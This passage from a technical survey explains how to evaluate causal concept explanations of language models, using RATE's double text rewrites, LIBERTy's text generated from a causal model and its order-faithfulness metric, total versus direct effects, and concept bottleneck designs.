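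Gao and Chen's method adds variables, computed from the text, that are orthogonal to the labelled concepts. They say these variables reduce the bias, but adding orthogonal variables to a least-squares fit doesn't change the coefficients of the labelled concepts, so the food effect would still be 2.4. The lower error more likely comes from a closer fit to each text, because the method predicts the new output and then subtracts the model's actual output on the original text.

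### Rewriting a text twice

Language models can edit text much more cheaply than people, but they often change more than instructed. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this with *reward models*, which score the quality of a language model's responses. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much starting with a vowel affected the score. The true effect should be close to zero.

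The language model GPT-4o corrected the typing errors whenever it rewrote a review to begin with a consonant. One misspelled review scored −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, so a comparison of the two suggests that the vowel costs 2 points. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. This version was also free of errors and scored −5.6. Their method compares the two rewritten texts, which gives the correct effect of zero:

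effect = score of the text rewritten twice (vowel restored) − score of the text rewritten once (vowel removed)

As the share of misspelled words increased, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Dec-CaCE has a similar advantage because any flaws shared by its two generated images cancel.

The method gives the right average if unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the concept. A language model that corrects spelling in both directions meets the first condition. A model that lengthens reviews when making them positive and shortens them when making them negative violates it, so the estimated effect of sentiment would include the effect of length.

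### Text from an explicit causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that even careful human edits are imperfect references, because an editor imagines how a text would differ instead of rerunning the process that produced it. They therefore built the process themselves for three datasets: interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, medical forum posts for predicting a disease, and personal statements for judging job applicants. An explicit causal model generates the concept values for each text, and GPT-4o writes the text from those values, a fictional persona and a template.

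To change a concept, they keep the persona, the template and all the random noise, set the new value, and recompute everything that depends on it. In the nursing data, for instance, age and years of experience each have three levels, numbered 0 to 2, and

experience = 0.8 · age + noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 2

With noise of 0.1, a nurse in the youngest group has experience level 0 (4–9 years). Moving the same nurse to the oldest group gives 0.8 · 2 + 0.1 = 1.7, which rounds to level 2 (20–25 years). GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the updated values, with no randomness in its choice of words.

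Besides the ICaCE error, Toker and colleagues introduce *order-faithfulness*, which measures whether an explanation ranks the effects of concept changes correctly. For every pair of changes to an input and every possible answer, it checks whether the explanation gives the larger effect to the right change. The score is the share of correct comparisons. Suppose three changes to a job application have these effects on the probability of "outstanding":

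| Change | True effect | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| More work experience | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Greater age | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Order-faithfulness | | 3/3 | 2/3 |

Explanation A gets every effect badly wrong, including the sign for age, but it ranks all three pairs correctly. Explanation B estimates every effect closely but wrongly ranks experience above education. Order-faithfulness therefore suits methods whose scores have no natural scale, but it can't replace a measure of error. Random rankings score about 0.5 if ties are rare.

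Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the generated data and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. Most of the explanation methods look for an existing text that has the new concept value and otherwise resembles the original. The table gives averages over all datasets and models, except for LEACE, which the team applied only to the disease data and the three trained models.

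| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edit by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

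The best method benefits from a matching network that won't always be available, a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as the explained models. When the explained model was also DeBERTa, the method's error was 0.16 and its order-faithfulness was 0.88. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48 and its order-faithfulness was 0.70, only slightly better than matching by concept probabilities (0.52 and 0.68).

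Edits by a language model ranked effects no better than chance, although an earlier study had found them better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because they edit much as people do, and people wrote its references. Toker and colleagues may also have slightly underrated the method. They describe the prompt in their main experiments as the best of four. But when they compared prompts on the job applications, one that told the model to hold every other concept fixed had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). The best matching method on that dataset still had a much higher order-faithfulness, at 0.72.

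The references also have weaknesses. People reading the generated texts could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. If GPT-4o leaves a concept out of a text, changing that concept's value may not change the information the explained model receives about it.

### Concepts that should move, and concepts that should not

In one nursing interview, Toker and colleagues changed a nurse's gender from male to female, and the causal model also changed the nurse's department from psychiatry to intensive care. The measured effect of gender is therefore a *total effect*, which includes everything that follows from the change, such as the effect of the new department. Measuring a *direct effect* requires holding the other concepts fixed, as CEBaB's editors tried to do.

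The total effect and the direct effect are both valid, but they measure different things. In the job-application data, gender influences an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so a model that never used gender itself could still show a total effect. An employer who wants to know whether a screening model treats a woman differently from a man with the same record therefore needs the direct effect.

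This complicates one of Toker and colleagues' conclusions. They measured each model's sensitivity to a concept by summing the absolute individual effects over all possible answers, and compared it with the concept's true effect in the generated data.

| Concept | True effect | Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, nursing | 1.271 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 |
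| Race, nursing | 0.484 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 |
| Race, job applications | 0.636 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 |
| Age, job applications | 0.913 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 |

They attribute the low sensitivity of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o to training that discourages the use of demographic information. That may be true, but neither model had learned from these datasets, so there was little reason to expect either to reproduce their effects. GPT-4o was also the most sensitive of the five models to race in the nursing data. Race influences a nurse's licence, department and seniority in that data, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o responded to race itself.

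The same issue arises in the concept layers of most CBMs, where overwriting one concept's value leaves the others unchanged, even if the concept would affect them in the world. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design that links the concepts in a causal graph, so that correcting one concept also updates those that depend on it. This design needed fewer corrections than others to improve accuracy on the dependent concepts and the task.

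Drawing such links doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that, in two designs, correcting concepts that should affect the answer only through other concepts barely changed task accuracy. This is probably because each concept's prediction relied mainly on its own evidence and hardly at all on the concepts linked to it.

Comparing the effect of changing a concept in the input with the effect of overwriting its slot can also wrongly suggest a fault in a model that works perfectly, because the first may be a total effect and the second a direct effect. If c1 causes c2 in the world, changing c1 in the input may change both values in the layer, while overwriting c1's slot changes only one. A fair comparison either holds the concepts that depend on c1 fixed in the input or updates them in the layer as well.

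### Correct effects from an impure representation

An input effect and a slot effect can agree and both be correct even if the representation is impure. The next table covers the other two-coin models. Each effect is the same for both concepts, and the true effect of either coin on the label is 0.5.

| Encoder | Answers 1 when | Input effect | Slot effect | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
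| Leaky | sum > 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Swapped (each value reports the other coin) | sum > 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.45 or 0.95 | sum > 1.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | sum > 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 |

The last encoder detects nothing, so changing a coin has no effect, but the label predictor responds strongly when a slot is overwritten. Measuring only the slot effects would suggest that the model uses both concepts well. The slot effect of the 0.45-or-0.95 encoder is too large only because of the encoder's unusual scale. Overwriting the slot with 0.45 and 0.95 gives the correct effect of 0.5.

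The swapped model passes both tests because averaging hides its errors, which are visible in the individual effects. For example, the input with c1 at 1 and c2 at 0 gives the concept values 0 and 1. Changing c1 to 0 in the input changes the answer from 1 to 0, but setting the slot for concept 1 to 0 has no effect because the slot is already 0.

Individual effects don't reveal the leak in the first row's encoder. For all four inputs, changing a coin leads to the same answer as overwriting its slot, because the leak's differences of 0.1 never push the sum across 0.5.
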